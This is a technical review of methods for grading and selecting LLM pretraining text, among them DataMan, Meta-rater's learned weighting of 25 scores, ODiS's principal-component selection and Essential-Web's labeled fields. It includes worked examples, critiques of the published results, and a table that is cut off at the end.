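| | Knowledge novelty | New knowledge and insight into the topic |
| | Professionalism | Specialist terms, correctly used |
| Unity | Coherence | Fluent text with clear logical links |
| | Topic focus | Few digressions |
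| | Style consistency | A steady style, changing only where it suits |
| | Language consistency | Little mixing of languages |
| Form | Accuracy | Few errors in grammar, spelling or reference |
| | Grammatical diversity | Varied and correct sentence structures |
| | Structural standardization | A clear structure and regular format |
| Invention | Creativity | Creative expression |
| | Originality | Little repeated or similar content |
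| Safety | Sensitivity | Careful handling of sensitive subjects |

Semantic density is the criterion closest to knowledge density, but a page can be free of padding and still contain few facts. Accuracy covers the language and not the truth of the content, so a well-edited page of false medical advice could get the highest score. None of the criteria measures how much a page would teach someone.

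Each document gets a grade from 1 to 5 on each of the 13 criteria, plus an overall score on the same scale. GPT-4-Turbo graded a sample of documents this way and assigned each one to one of 15 domains, such as medicine, finance or law. The researchers then fine-tuned DataMan, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to give the same grades and domain labels. DataMan graded a corpus of 447 billion tokens.

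Human experts agreed with DataMan's grades 95% of the time, which is surprisingly high given how often JQL's human raters disagreed. The experts' task was probably easier than grading pages blind on a five-point scale.

For the test runs, the researchers selected documents by grade, mixed them across sources and domains to reach 30 billion tokens, and trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on each selection. The model trained on documents with an overall score of 5 did best. It beat a model trained on 50% more text drawn at random, and it also beat the strongest earlier method on benchmarks, perplexity and following instructions. In a further experiment, continued training on highly graded text from a single domain improved results in that domain.

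This is good evidence that the overall score finds useful text, but weaker evidence for the researchers' method of finding the criteria. Any sensible rubric could include an overall score, which is the judge's general verdict on a page. The grades correlated only weakly with perplexity, although the researchers had used perplexity to choose the examples. Most of the 13 criteria are qualities that a handbook on writing would list, so the strong model might have named them without reading any documents. To test this, researchers could ask the model for criteria without showing it any documents, then train on the text selected with those criteria.

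### Meta-rater's four new axes

DataMan leaves it to the judge to combine the criteria into an overall score. Zhuang and colleagues, mostly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wanted to find the combination by experiment. They first wrote four rubrics of their own, each with grades from 0 to 5:

- **Professionalism** is how much expertise a reader needs. Nursery rhymes earn one point, popular science two, advanced textbooks and academic papers four, and patents and the most demanding papers five. It develops QuRating's question about required expertise.
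- **Readability** is how clear, coherent and free of errors the text is.
- **Reasoning** starts with a single causal link or simple judgement. Three points require several connected arguments, and five require complex reasoning that draws on more than one discipline, as in a discussion of mathematical models.
- **Cleanliness** covers correct formatting, complete sentences and the absence of links and advertisements. The judge picks one of five levels, from serious problems to perfect, and doesn't add up points.

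The professionalism criterion is nearly the opposite of FineWeb-Edu's rubric. The university notes on enzymes would get about 4 for professionalism and the children's lesson on evaporation 1 or 2, whereas the lesson got the higher grade under FineWeb-Edu's rubric.

To choose a judge, Zhuang and colleagues had seven models grade 1,000 documents and compared the rankings with GPT-4's. Llama 3.3 70B came closest on all four axes. No human graded the documents, so the test measures only agreement with GPT-4. Llama then graded about a million documents from SlimPajama, the corpus that QuRating had used, though the paper's main text gives the number as 500,000. For each axis, the researchers trained a student model on these grades, using ModernBERT, a text classifier with 149 million parameters. It reads up to 4,096 tokens, which covers over 95% of the documents in full. The students' F1 scores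 ranged from 87.5% to 91.6%.

Some of the grades look wrong, however. Zhuang and colleagues print a sample document for each grade, and their example of a 5 for reasoning is a review of a jazz album. A news report about a student's death after jumping onto a freight train got a 4, and an announcement of a concert hall's first four shows got a 3. These are only the openings of the documents, but a jazz review seems unlikely to meet the criteria for a 5.

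The reasoning grades are also oddly distributed. About 14% of documents got a 5, but only 3% got a 4 and another 3% got a 3. On a scale where each point is harder to earn than the one before, the top grade should be the rarest. For readability, 88% of documents got a 4 or 5, and for cleanliness 77% did, so those grades do little to distinguish between pages.

### From 25 scores to one

Zhuang and colleagues added 21 existing scores to their four. Eleven are simple statistics, such as the number of words, the share of lines that end in punctuation and the share of the text taken up by repeated phrases. Three measure how much more probable a page's words are in books, Wikipedia or mathematical text than in the ordinary corpus. The other seven come from trained models: four from QuRating, one from FineWeb-Edu's student, and two from another project's classifiers, which detect advertisements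 and judge fluency.

To combine them, Zhuang and colleagues adapted RegMix, a method for choosing how much text to take from each source. Theirs works as follows:

1. Draw 25 random weights, one for each score.
2. Give every document a total, which is the sum of its scores multiplied by their weights.
3. Take the documents with the highest totals until there is enough text for a small training run.
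4. Train a proxy, a model of 18 million parameters, on half a billion tokens of that text.
5. Measure the proxy's loss on a fixed validation set. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until there are 256 proxies, each with its own weights and its own loss.
7. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the weights.
8. Generate a large number of new weightings, predict the loss for each, and average the few with the lowest predictions.

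The method is designed so that its last step needs no more training runs. The regression can estimate the loss for thousands of weightings that no proxy has tried. Its only inputs are the 25 weights, so it uses no information about the pages. Training all 256 proxies took less than 1% of the computation needed for the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the main test.

This invented example of the steps uses two axes, reasoning and cleanliness, and three proxies. Four pages have a grade on each axis, and only two pages can be selected.

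| Page | Reasoning | Cleanliness | Total at weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total at 0.5 and 0.5 | Total at 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with garbled symbols | 5 | 1 | **4.6** | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Essay comparing two theories | 4 | 3 | **3.9** | **3.5** | 3.1 |
| News analysis | 3 | 4 | 3.1 | **3.5** | **3.9** |
| Hotel description | 1 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.0 | **4.6** |

Bold totals mark the pages that each weighting selects. Suppose the three proxies trained on these selections have losses of 4.8, 4.5 and 5.0. If w is the weight for reasoning and 1 − w the weight for cleanliness, the parabola through the three results is

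loss = 4.5 − 0.25(w − 0.5) + 2.5(w − 0.5)².

The predicted loss is lowest, at 4.494, when w = 0.55. The best weights are therefore 0.55 for reasoning and 0.45 for cleanliness, a combination that none of the proxies used. With these weights the totals are 3.20, 3.55, 3.45 and 2.80, so the essay and the news analysis are still selected. Changing the weights matters only when it changes which pages are selected, and in a real corpus of many millions of documents even a small change moves some pages across the cutoff.

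A parabola can model the loss when only one weight varies. With 25 weights, the corresponding formula has 351 coefficients, because it needs a term for every weight, every square and every pair, and 256 proxies cannot determine them all. Zhuang and colleagues instead used LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It can fit an irregular surface, which they needed because the loss had several separate low points. But 256 results are still few for 25 weights, and scores rose with the number of proxies. Averaging their results over the eight benchmarks gives 45.9% for 128 proxies, 47.0% for 256 and 47.3% for 512. With 128 proxies, the method would have done slightly worse than selecting by QuRating's educational value, which gave 46.2%.

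### What the weights show

QuRating's educational value received the largest weight, 5.64%. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) highlights this result, which is consistent with what Wettig and colleagues found when they trained models on data selected by each of their ratings separately. The table compares some of the weights with the average benchmark score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens selected by the corresponding quality measure alone. The model trained on randomly selected tokens averaged 43.8%.

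| Score | Learned weight | Benchmark average when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value (QuRating) | 5.64% | 46.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu's student | 4.93% | 45.8% |
| Facts and trivia (QuRating) | 4.77% | 46.1% |
| Reasoning | 4.44% | 45.3% |
| Professionalism | 4.05% | 45.3% |
| Readability | 3.93% | 45.9% |
| Required expertise (QuRating) | 3.73% | 45.3% |
| Cleanliness | 1.17% | 45.7% |
| Writing style (QuRating) | 0.05% | 45.8% |

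The weights are a poor guide to how useful each score is by itself. Writing style has almost no weight, and Zhuang and colleagues say this agrees with QuRating, where text selected for style did no better than a random sample. But in their own test, selecting for style beat the random sample by two points. Readability has a smaller weight than reasoning but did better alone. Half of all documents have the top readability grade, so selecting 5% of the corpus by that grade is close to drawing at random from the more readable half. It still did as well as selecting with FineWeb-Edu's student.

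One explanation is that the scores overlap. If two scores rank pages in nearly the same order, the regression can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on which pages are selected. The three scores for resemblance to books, Wikipedia and mathematics had rank correlations above 0.95 with one another, so their separate weights mean little. The ratings from trained models overlapped less, with correlations mostly below 0.6. Another method, ODiS, removes the correlation between its axes before it selects pages.

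The percentages are also hard to interpret because the scores have different scales. Word counts in the corpus run into the hundreds of thousands, while FineWeb-Edu's grades stop at 5. Zhuang and colleagues do not mention converting the scores to a common scale. If they did not convert them, the largest raw numbers would dominate the total whatever their weights. If they did, the learned weighting is close to an equal one, except that it nearly drops cleanliness, writing style and average word length. The other 22 of the 25 weights lie between 3.7% and 5.6%, and an equal share would be 4%.

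All 25 weights are positive, including those for two measures of how much of a page consists of repeated phrases (4.7% each). Unless the researchers reversed those measures first, which they don't mention, repetition would raise a page's score.

### How much the combination gained

Whatever the individual weights mean, the combined score did select better text than any single one. These are the benchmark averages for several ways of combining scores, again with 1.3 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens:

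| Rule for combining | Four new axes | All 11 ratings from trained models | All 25 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 44.1% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Only pages that do well on every axis | 45.2% | – | – |
| Learned weights | 46.4% | 46.6% | 47.0% |

A plain average of the four new axes did worse than any one of them alone, so adding axes can hurt when they are combined poorly. Requiring a page to do well on every axis worked a little better, but it discarded so much text that Zhuang and colleagues could try it only with sets of four scores. This requirement suits JQL's three students, which share one rubric, better than it suits separate axes, since a well-reasoned page can still be badly formatted.

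The model trained on text selected with Meta-rater's learned weights on all 25 scores beat random selection by 3.2 percentage points. It also beat a model trained on twice as many random tokens, which reached 45.7%. Its lead over selection by QuRating's educational value, the best single score, was only 0.85 points. It was 6.5 points better on RACE, a reading comprehension test, and 4.3 points better on SciQ, a set of science questions, but 4.9 points worse on HellaSwag and almost level on ARC. A different set of benchmarks could easily have reversed the ranking of these two methods. Zhuang and colleagues also report only one result per method, with no repeated runs to show how much of a lead under one point is due to chance.

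The MMLU results don't help settle the matter, because every model tested, up to 7.2 billion parameters, scored between 25% and 27%, little better than guessing.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) gives better evidence that combining signals helps. It uses a different kind of score, ranking text by the neurons the text activates in a language model. Combining that ranking with FineWeb-Edu's student improved results by 1.8% on average over the student alone. On the harder part of ARC, the combination scored 35.4%, and the two rankings scored 34.7% and 34.3% separately.

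These weighted sums all grade each page by itself, so they cannot reflect that a tenth lesson on photosynthesis adds less to a corpus than the first. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) describes a method that instead scores the selected set as a whole for quality and diversity, and gradually adjusts each page's chance of selection to improve both.

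### Larger models and other pools

The weights come from models of 18 million parameters, so they are useful only if what helps such a model also helps a much larger one. Zhuang and colleagues checked this by repeating the search with proxies of 46 million parameters. The data selected with the two sets of weights overlapped by 94.6%, which is close agreement given that each selection is a small part of the corpus. But the check compares two tiny models, and the larger one is still about 29 times smaller than the main test model.

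They also trained larger models on data selected with the learned weights:

| Parameters | Training tokens (billions) | Random selection | Educational value (QuRating) | Meta-rater, 25 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 million | 3 | 31.6% | 31.6% | 32.1% |
| 407 million | 6 | 34.7% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 30 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| 3.3 billion | 100 | 53.0% | – | 54.7% |
| 7.2 billion | 150 | 52.1% | – | 55.2% |

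Meta-rater's selection still beats random selection at the two largest model sizes, so its weights carry over in that sense. But the table includes no models of those sizes trained on the best single score, so it's unclear whether 25 weighted scores are still better than one. The 7.2-billion-parameter model also did worse than the 3.3-billion one when both were trained on randomly selected text, even though it was trained on more tokens. It was probably undertrained or poorly tuned, which makes its 3.1-point gain less informative. On NaturalQuestions, a test of factual recall, it scored 10.4% with Meta-rater's selection and 10.9% with random selection.

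Proxies this small also call for caution because the search minimizes validation loss, and in QuRating's test runs lower perplexity did not always bring better exam scores. A model with 18 million parameters can learn which words tend to follow one another but very little about chemistry or argument. That may be why the simple counts received 47% of the total weight, compared with 40% for the 11 ratings from trained models.

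The weights may also depend on the pool of text. SlimPajama mixes several sources, and Zhuang and colleagues kept each source's share fixed in the main experiments. When they selected only from Common Crawl, the benchmark average fell from 47.0% to 45.2%, with the largest drop on common-sense tests. They take this as evidence that a corpus needs diverse sources. Another possible explanation is that the weights suit web pages less well, but the experiment can't distinguish the two without a random selection from Common Crawl for comparison. Most pretraining corpora consist mainly of web pages, so a developer would want that comparison before reusing the weights.

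The individual scores may carry over to new data better than the weights do. *MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) transferred English quality signals to a single rater that covers 17 languages. A developer could score a new pool of text with such a rater, then train new proxy models on that pool to find new weights.

Finding new weights would take little computation, but grading the pool would take a lot. Zhuang and colleagues estimate that computing the ratings from trained models took 1.4 times as much computation as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and their four new student models account for more than three quarters of that. With the learned weights, the model needed only 15 billion tokens to match one trained on 30 billion random tokens, so the grading used 1.4 training runs' worth of computation to save half a run. Grading saves computation overall only when developers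 reuse the scores or train a much larger model. For the 3.3-billion-parameter model, it took 17% as much computation as training.

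## ODiS: separate scales for knowledge, reasoning and education

Meta-rater uses learned weights to combine 25 scores into one total, so a page that is excellent on one axis can rank below a page that is fairly good on most. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Orthogonal Diversity-Aware Selection (ODiS), a method that keeps several scores separate and takes the best pages on each. The team, from Tsinghua University, Microsoft Research and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, graded pages on 11 axes and published the full prompt for each.

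### The scales

The judge was an OpenAI model that the paper does not name. For each axis it reads an extract and a description of every grade, justifies its choice in up to 50 words and then gives the grade. Four of the axes cover properties that other rubrics tend to mix together. In paraphrase, their grades mean:

| Grade | Knowledge depth | Knowledge richness | Reasoning | Educational value |
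|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No meaningful or accurate knowledge | No concrete facts | No sign of thinking | Nothing worth learning |
| 1 | Common knowledge, up to school grade 1 | One or two unconnected facts | Claims without causes or inferences | Something worth learning, perhaps amid much irrelevant text |
| 2 | Simple ideas, very short explanations, school grades 2–4 | Several useful points with some details or examples | Simple analysis, or direct use of a known technique | Much worth learning, fluent, perhaps incomplete |
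| 3 | Foundations in some detail, school grades 5–7 | A well-rounded discussion that explains its ideas clearly | Several approaches to a problem, or the trade-offs between them | Dense, clear and focused, like a textbook extract |
| 4 | Principles, evidence and implications, school grades 8–12 | Dense, nuanced and well connected, with breadth and depth | Long chains of steps, or patterns from specialised sciences | – |
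| 5 | College or graduate level | – | A new and creative solution to a specialised problem | – |

The knowledge depth scale mostly measures how much schooling a reader needs. Explanations get longer as the score rises, and a text that scores 3 may require the reader to follow cause and effect. But the step from 4 to 5 depends on the audience. A thorough high-school chapter on evolution gets a 4, while a shallow abstract about gene sequencing could get a 5 because only specialists know its contents.

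The prompt for knowledge richness includes an instruction to look for "knowledge density", but the grade depends on more than the number of facts per word. The number of facts separates a 1 from a 2. To get a 3, a page must also explain its ideas, and to get a 4, it must connect them.

The reasoning grades measure different qualities. A ten-line proof that uses one method fits the description of a 4 but not of a 3, because it considers no alternatives. A careful comparison of two insurance policies fits the description of a 3 even though it has no long chain of steps. A 5 requires innovation, which a judge can hardly assess from one extract.

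The maximum score for educational value is 3, and a text needs only one piece of useful information to score 1. The scale covers teaching at any level from kindergarten to graduate school, so the university notes on enzymes, which FineWeb-Edu's wording limits to 3 out of 5, could get the full score.

The other seven axes are:

- **Coherence** (0 to 4): grammar and logical flow.
- **Conciseness** (0 to 4): little repetition or filler.
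- **Spelling accuracy** (0 to 4): correct spelling and choice of words.
- **Practical helpfulness** (0 to 4): how many people could use the knowledge. Advice for under 1% of readers gets a 2, and advice on a frequent problem for over 10% gets a 4.
- **Comprehension difficulty** (0 to 5): how few people could understand the text. A weather report gets a 1 and a proof in quantum physics a 5.
- **Factual accuracy** (0 to 3): the absence of errors.
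- **Completeness** (0 to 4): how fully the text covers its topic and supplies context.

Depth and difficulty overlap heavily, since specialist text gets a 5 on both. The accuracy prompt tells the judge to ignore facts it does not know, so a page of obscure false claims could get full marks.

### One paragraph on four scales

This invented paragraph, about a drug that prevents blood clots, could come from a pharmacist's handbook:

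> Warfarin inhibits vitamin K epoxide reductase. It lowers the activity of clotting factors II, VII, IX and X. Its half-life is about 40 hours, and 99% of the drug binds to albumin. The liver enzyme CYP2C9 breaks down the S form, and CYP1A2 and CYP3A4 break down the R form.

| Axis | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge depth | 5 of 5 | Few people outside medicine know these details |
| Knowledge richness | 2 of 4 | Several useful facts, but no explanation |
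| Reasoning | 1 of 5 | Claims with no inference between them |
| Educational value | 3 of 3 | Dense, clear and focused, like a pharmacology textbook |

A strict judge might lower the last grade to 2 because the paragraph gives so little context. Now suppose the handbook continues:

The drug blocks the production of new clotting factors but leaves those already in the blood. Its full effect therefore takes several days. A patient with a fresh clot cannot wait that long, so doctors start heparin at the same time.

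Reasoning rises to 2 because the text now analyses a simple problem, and richness probably rises to 3 because it now explains some of its facts. Depth and educational value stay the same. A single total score would hide most of these differences.

### Counting terms and steps

Developers can also define these properties by counting. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLMs via High-Knowledge Data Selection*, define knowledge density as the number of "knowledge elements" (terms for concepts, facts or theories) in a text divided by its number of tokens. They compiled a list of 5 million such terms from Wikipedia titles, keywords of academic articles and terms that GPT-4 extracted from Wikipedia. A string-matching program running on ordinary processors then finds the listed terms in each text.

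If the first warfarin passage has 80 tokens and nine of its terms are on the list, its density is 9/80, or 0.11. Adding the continuation would lower the density, because it has fewer technical terms for its length, although it raises two of the ODiS grades. Falsely stating that warfarin activates the enzyme would leave the density unchanged, and repeating a term would increase it.

To reward variety, Duan and colleagues add a second measure, coverage, which is the number of different listed terms in the text divided by the length of the whole list. The final score is

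density × ln(1 + coverage).

Coverage is so small, about two in a million for nine terms, that the logarithm almost equals coverage itself, and the score is close to density times coverage. A text ten times as long, with the same density and no repeated terms, has ten times the coverage and about ten times the score. This favours long documents, and books, research papers and legal texts did score highly.

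Duan and colleagues chose the formula from nine candidates because it agreed best with three annotators who had compared 2,000 pairs of texts. The annotators' instructions used Ask-LLM's definition of an informative text, which also covers formatting and harmlessness. So the formula counts knowledge, but it was chosen to match human judgments of general quality.

They then trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 10 billion English and 10 billion Chinese tokens. Training on the top-scored text gave an average of 35.1% over a set of English and Chinese tests, compared with 32.5% for random text and 31.0% for text sampled by score at a temperature of 2. The last result is odd, because such a sample is a compromise between random and top-scored text and should fall between the other two. The tests may be too unstable to show which way of selecting is better. Duan and colleagues also trained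 Llama 3 8B on another 100 billion tokens. The high-scoring text raised its result on a Chinese counterpart of MMLU to 57.5%, compared with 53.7% for random text, but on MMLU itself the lead was only half a point.

For reasoning, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming with Data*, use a scale that depends on the number of inferences that build on one another:

- **1:** statements with no logical dependence.
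- **2:** single inferences, such as one cause and its effect.
- **3:** a sequence of two or three steps, in which one conclusion is a premise for the next.
- **4:** four or more steps, or a conclusion that needs several independent premises.
- **5:** five or more steps, perhaps with nested conditions or a proof by contradiction.

The warfarin continuation has a chain of three steps. Old clotting factors remain, so warfarin takes days to reach its full effect. A patient with a fresh clot therefore needs something else, so doctors add heparin. The continuation gets a 3 on this scale but only a 2 on the ODiS scale, because it doesn't compare alternatives. The comparison of insurance policies might score higher on the ODiS scale than on this one.

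The counts are easier to check than a word like "exceptional", but long chains soon reach the top of the scale. After filtering textbook-level documents on this and other scales, Pan and colleagues had a model extract the main chain of reasoning from each passage they kept. The chains averaged nine steps, although some steps were only events in sequence. They also grade "prerequisite density", the amount a reader must already know, which is closer to QuRating's required expertise than to a count of facts. They used the scales to prepare fine-tuning data in 16 academic subjects, so their results are not evidence about pretraining text.

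### Why the top-scored pages did worst

ODiS began with an experiment on how strictly to select text. He et al. scored pages from Nemotron-CC and trained models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. One model trained on the 100 billion top-scored tokens, and the others trained on samples from wider pools, up to the top 900 billion. The model trained on the top-scored tokens did worst. Even the widest pool is about a seventh of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens, so every selection was strict if the researchers scored the whole corpus.

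Their explanation is that the top-scored pages are too similar. To check this, they computed embeddings for 1,000 random texts from pools of different sizes. Texts from larger pools were further apart on average and covered more of a two-dimensional map. The pages ODiS selected were also further apart than those from a larger pool chosen by score.

*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* also links strict selection to lost variety, reporting that pages with high quality scores lie close together. Models trained on such pages improved quickly at first and then levelled off. In one test with more duplicated text, a model trained on the top 20% of pages by quality ended up worse than one trained on the unfiltered data. But selecting only for diversity also did worse than not selecting, because it removed too many good pages.

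*DOSE* (2026), a study of data for models that handle both text and images, found that weighted random sampling beat taking the top-scored examples for every scoring method when both used the same scores. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the *DataComp-LM* classifier kept too few web pages about code. Models trained on its selection did worse at code than models trained on a selection made for diversity.

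He et al. describe their analysis of why top-scored data performs badly as the first. But *Combatting Dimensional Collapse in LLM Pre-Training Data via Submodular File Selection* had already linked lost diversity to poor general performance, for pages chosen by their resemblance to Wikipedia and books.

The ODiS result has another possible explanation. Several of the 11 axes reward difficulty, so the top-scored pages are probably the hardest as well as the most alike. Widening the pool makes the text both more varied and easier, and either change could help a small model. In QuRating, taking only the top-rated pages did badly for required expertise but not for educational value, which suggests that the choice of property matters as well as how strictly pages are selected. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing selections with the same average difficulty but different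 amounts of variety.

### From 11 axes to four components

If the axes are correlated, the top pages on one axis will often be the top pages on another. He et al. measured the correlations on 460,000 pages from FineWeb-Edu, probably the same sample that Llama 3 had graded. Nearly every pair of axes was correlated, but most correlations were below 0.5. Richness correlated moderately with both depth and completeness.

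To remove the overlap, ODiS uses principal component analysis, a standard method that replaces correlated scores with uncorrelated ones. Each new score, called a component, is a weighted sum of the old scores. The first component varies as much as possible from page to page. The second varies as much as possible while having no correlation with the first, and so on. The procedure is:

1. The judge grades the reference pages on all 11 axes.
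2. The researchers subtract the average from each axis and compute the components.
3. They keep the first few, normally four.
4. For each component, they train a student, based on the small language model RoBERTa, to predict the component's value from the text.
5. The students score the pages of Nemotron-CC.
6. Each component gets an equal share of the budget, 25 of the 100 billion tokens, and ODiS fills it with the pages that score highest on that component.
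7. The corpus is the union of the four selections.

One formula in the paper requires a page to pass all four thresholds, but the algorithm takes the union of the four selections. Only the union makes sense, because the selections overlap by about 2% and requiring all four would leave almost nothing.

In an invented example, six pages have grades for richness and reasoning, and the average on each axis is 2.

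| Page | Richness | Reasoning | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review article | 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Textbook section | 3 | 3 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Encyclopedia entry | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Solved logic puzzle | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Local news item | 1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Product page | 0 | 0 | −2.83 | 0 |

Both axes have a variance of 2.4, and their covariance is 1.6, which makes the correlation 1.6/2.4, or 0.67. When two axes have equal variances and a positive correlation, the components are simply their sum and their difference. With x and y as the grades minus their averages, they are

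component 1 = (x + y)/√2, component 2 = (x − y)/√2.

Their variances are 2.4 + 1.6 = 4.0 and 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, so the first component accounts for 83% of the variation. Their correlation is zero.

If there is room for only two pages, selecting by total grade keeps the review article and the textbook section. ODiS keeps the best page on each component, the review article and the encyclopedia entry. This selection is more varied, as intended, but the encyclopedia entry replaces a textbook section with the same grade for richness and a better one for reasoning. Component 2 measures the balance between the two axes, not quality. Its direction is also arbitrary, since (y − x)/√2 would work equally well and would select the logic puzzle.

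The same problem can arise with 11 axes. If they are all positively correlated, the first component adds them up and every later one must subtract some axes from others. Yet He and colleagues treat a high score on any component as high quality, and they give no rule for choosing a component's direction. They acknowledge that the components are hard to interpret. A rubric lets a developer say in plain language what to select, but that advantage is lost when selection depends on a mixture of 11 rubrics.

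The length of each scale also matters, because subtracting the averages does not equalise how widely the grades vary, and axes that run to 5 can outweigh those that stop at 3. This may partly explain why the first component mostly follows knowledge quality and comprehension difficulty.

### The results, with corrected averages

He and colleagues compared ODiS with several baselines. Two use perplexity, and DSIR picks pages whose wording resembles a reference collection. "Component average" is the mean of the four component scores, which again gives a single score. "Top" means the 100 billion highest-scored tokens, and "sample" means 100 billion tokens drawn from the top 700 billion. The averages in the last column are recomputed from the five test results, and all results are in percent.

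| Selection | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | SciQ | PIQA | Published average | Recomputed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.0 | 62.7 | 58.3 | 85.5 | 74.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| High-quality part of Nemotron-CC | 37.3 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 83.9 | 73.6 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Perplexity, top | 37.9 | 62.8 | 54.7 | 83.4 | 74.7 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Perplexity, sample | 36.1 | 64.3 | 58.4 | 85.8 | 74.8 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
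| DSIR | 27.8 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 78.5 | 71.0 | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| Component average, top | 35.3 | 64.8 | 53.3 | 71.9 | 74.5 | 58.6 | **60.0** |
| Component average, sample | 39.2 | 57.9 | 58.9 | 80.6 | 75.1 | 63.7 | **62.3** |
| ODiS | 41.6 | 66.9 | 58.4 | 87.2 | 77.4 | 66.0 | **66.3** |

The scores in three rows do not match their published averages. Two rows would match if their ARC-Easy results were swapped, so those entries are probably in the wrong rows. The error in the ODiS row has no obvious cause.

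The paper labels the fourth test SIQA (Social IQA), but it is almost certainly SciQ. The appendix lists SciQ among the five chosen tests, and the paper's models score 72 to 87% on the fourth test, while 1.1-billion-parameter models in experiments by Ma and colleagues scored only 44 to 46% on Social IQA. Three of the five tests therefore consist of science questions.

The main results hold after these corrections. ODiS has the highest average whichever figures are right, about two points above the best baseline and about three above random selection. Sampling from a wider pool by the component average scores two to five points higher than taking the top pages, depending on the swap. The claim that ODiS wins in every category does not hold, since sampling by the component average did slightly better on HellaSwag. Most of ODiS's gain over random selection is in science. It raises the average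 of the three science tests by 4.1 points and that of HellaSwag and PIQA by 1.5.

Results for single components show that they select different kinds of text. A model trained on the top pages of the third component scored 61.8% on HellaSwag and 55.5% on ARC-Easy. With the top pages of the fourth, the scores were 44.8% and 70.4%. Sampling from the top 700 billion tokens instead of taking the top 100 billion raised the published average for every component, by 2.0 to 6.3 points. (The PIQA entries for the four "top" selections must be wrong, since they are below the 50% expected from guessing and do not fit the averages.)

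Sampling with the third component alone reached 64.8%, closing more than half of the gap between random selection and ODiS. Much of the benefit may therefore come from selecting less strictly, which QuRating does with a temperature and no components.

He and colleagues also varied the number of components:

| Components | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | SciQ | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
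| 1 | 36.4 | 60.4 | 43.1 | 81.1 | 64.4 | 57.1 |
| 2 | 35.8 | 61.1 | 53.7 | 83.0 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| 3 | 36.4 | 60.9 | 59.4 | 79.1 | 77.5 | 62.6 |
| 4 | 40.5 | 65.7 | 57.4 | 87.2 | 77.2 | 65.6 |
| 5 | 39.4 | 66.9 | 56.9 | 88.0 | 76.7 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 42.5 | 71.0 | 56.1 | 87.2 | 76.0 | 66.5 |

They conclude that performance levels off after four components, but the sixth adds another point. That may be noise, since the row for four components describes the same set-up as the ODiS row in the main table, yet its average is 0.7 points lower. The trends on individual tests are clearer. From three components to six, ARC-Easy rises by ten points while HellaSwag falls by more than three, and with six components the average of HellaSwag and PIQA is slightly below that of random selection. A set of tests with less science might have favoured three components.

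The token budget is fixed, so each added component leaves fewer tokens for the others; with six, each gets about 17 billion. Adding a component therefore changes both the variety of the text and the strictness of the selection. He and colleagues also report no model trained on a union of the top pages from the original axes, such as depth, reasoning and helpfulness, so it is unclear whether removing the correlations helps or whether taking the best pages from several lists would be enough.

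## Essential-Web: many labels in place of one score

ODiS still produces one finished selection, because its developers fix the number of components and the share of tokens for each. Essential AI lets the people who use its data make the selection. *Essential-Web v1.0* describes the corpus the company released in June 2025, which contains 23.6 billion web pages, each labeled in 12 fields. To build a chemistry corpus, a developer can write a short query for pages about chemistry that show some reasoning and aren't product listings, whereas the usual method would start by training a chemistry classifier.

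### The twelve fields

Three of the fields give a page's subject in increasing detail. They use an open counterpart of the Dewey Decimal system, so a lesson on quadratic equations gets 5 for science, 51 for mathematics and 512 for algebra. Two more give the type of page, such as a news article or a tutorial, and another two flag damage from converting the page to plain text. The remaining five are close to the axes of other rubrics:

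| Field | Values |
|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | None (facts only); basic (minimal explanation); intermediate (some connected steps); advanced (multi-step reasoning, well explained); exceptional (original insights, proofs or long chains of thought) |
| Education level | General audience; high school; undergraduate; graduate or expert |
| Technical correctness | Flawed; partially correct; mostly correct; highly correct; exceptionally correct |
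| Bloom cognitive process | Remember; understand; apply; analyze; evaluate; create |
| Bloom knowledge domain | Factual; conceptual; procedural; metacognitive (awareness of how one learns) |

The judge picks one value per field and may add a second if the page fits two.

Essential-Web has no field that grades educational value or knowledge density. Its education level field records how much schooling a reader needs without treating a higher or lower level as better, whereas FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives advanced pages lower scores.

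The technical correctness field measures both accuracy and rigour. Its top value calls for formal proofs or precise calculations, so an accurate recipe is unlikely to earn it. The two Bloom fields come from the 2001 revision of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme for classifying learning goals. Essential AI gave the judge only the names of the Bloom values and relied on the judge's prior knowledge of the scheme.

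### How far the judges agree

Essential AI tested four judges on 2,017 random pages, using labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as references. It measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that allows up to two labels per field and counts two annotators as agreeing if they share at least one. The table gives the average kappa over the two references. The last column is for the student, which was trained on labels from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

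| Field | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 14B | Student 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
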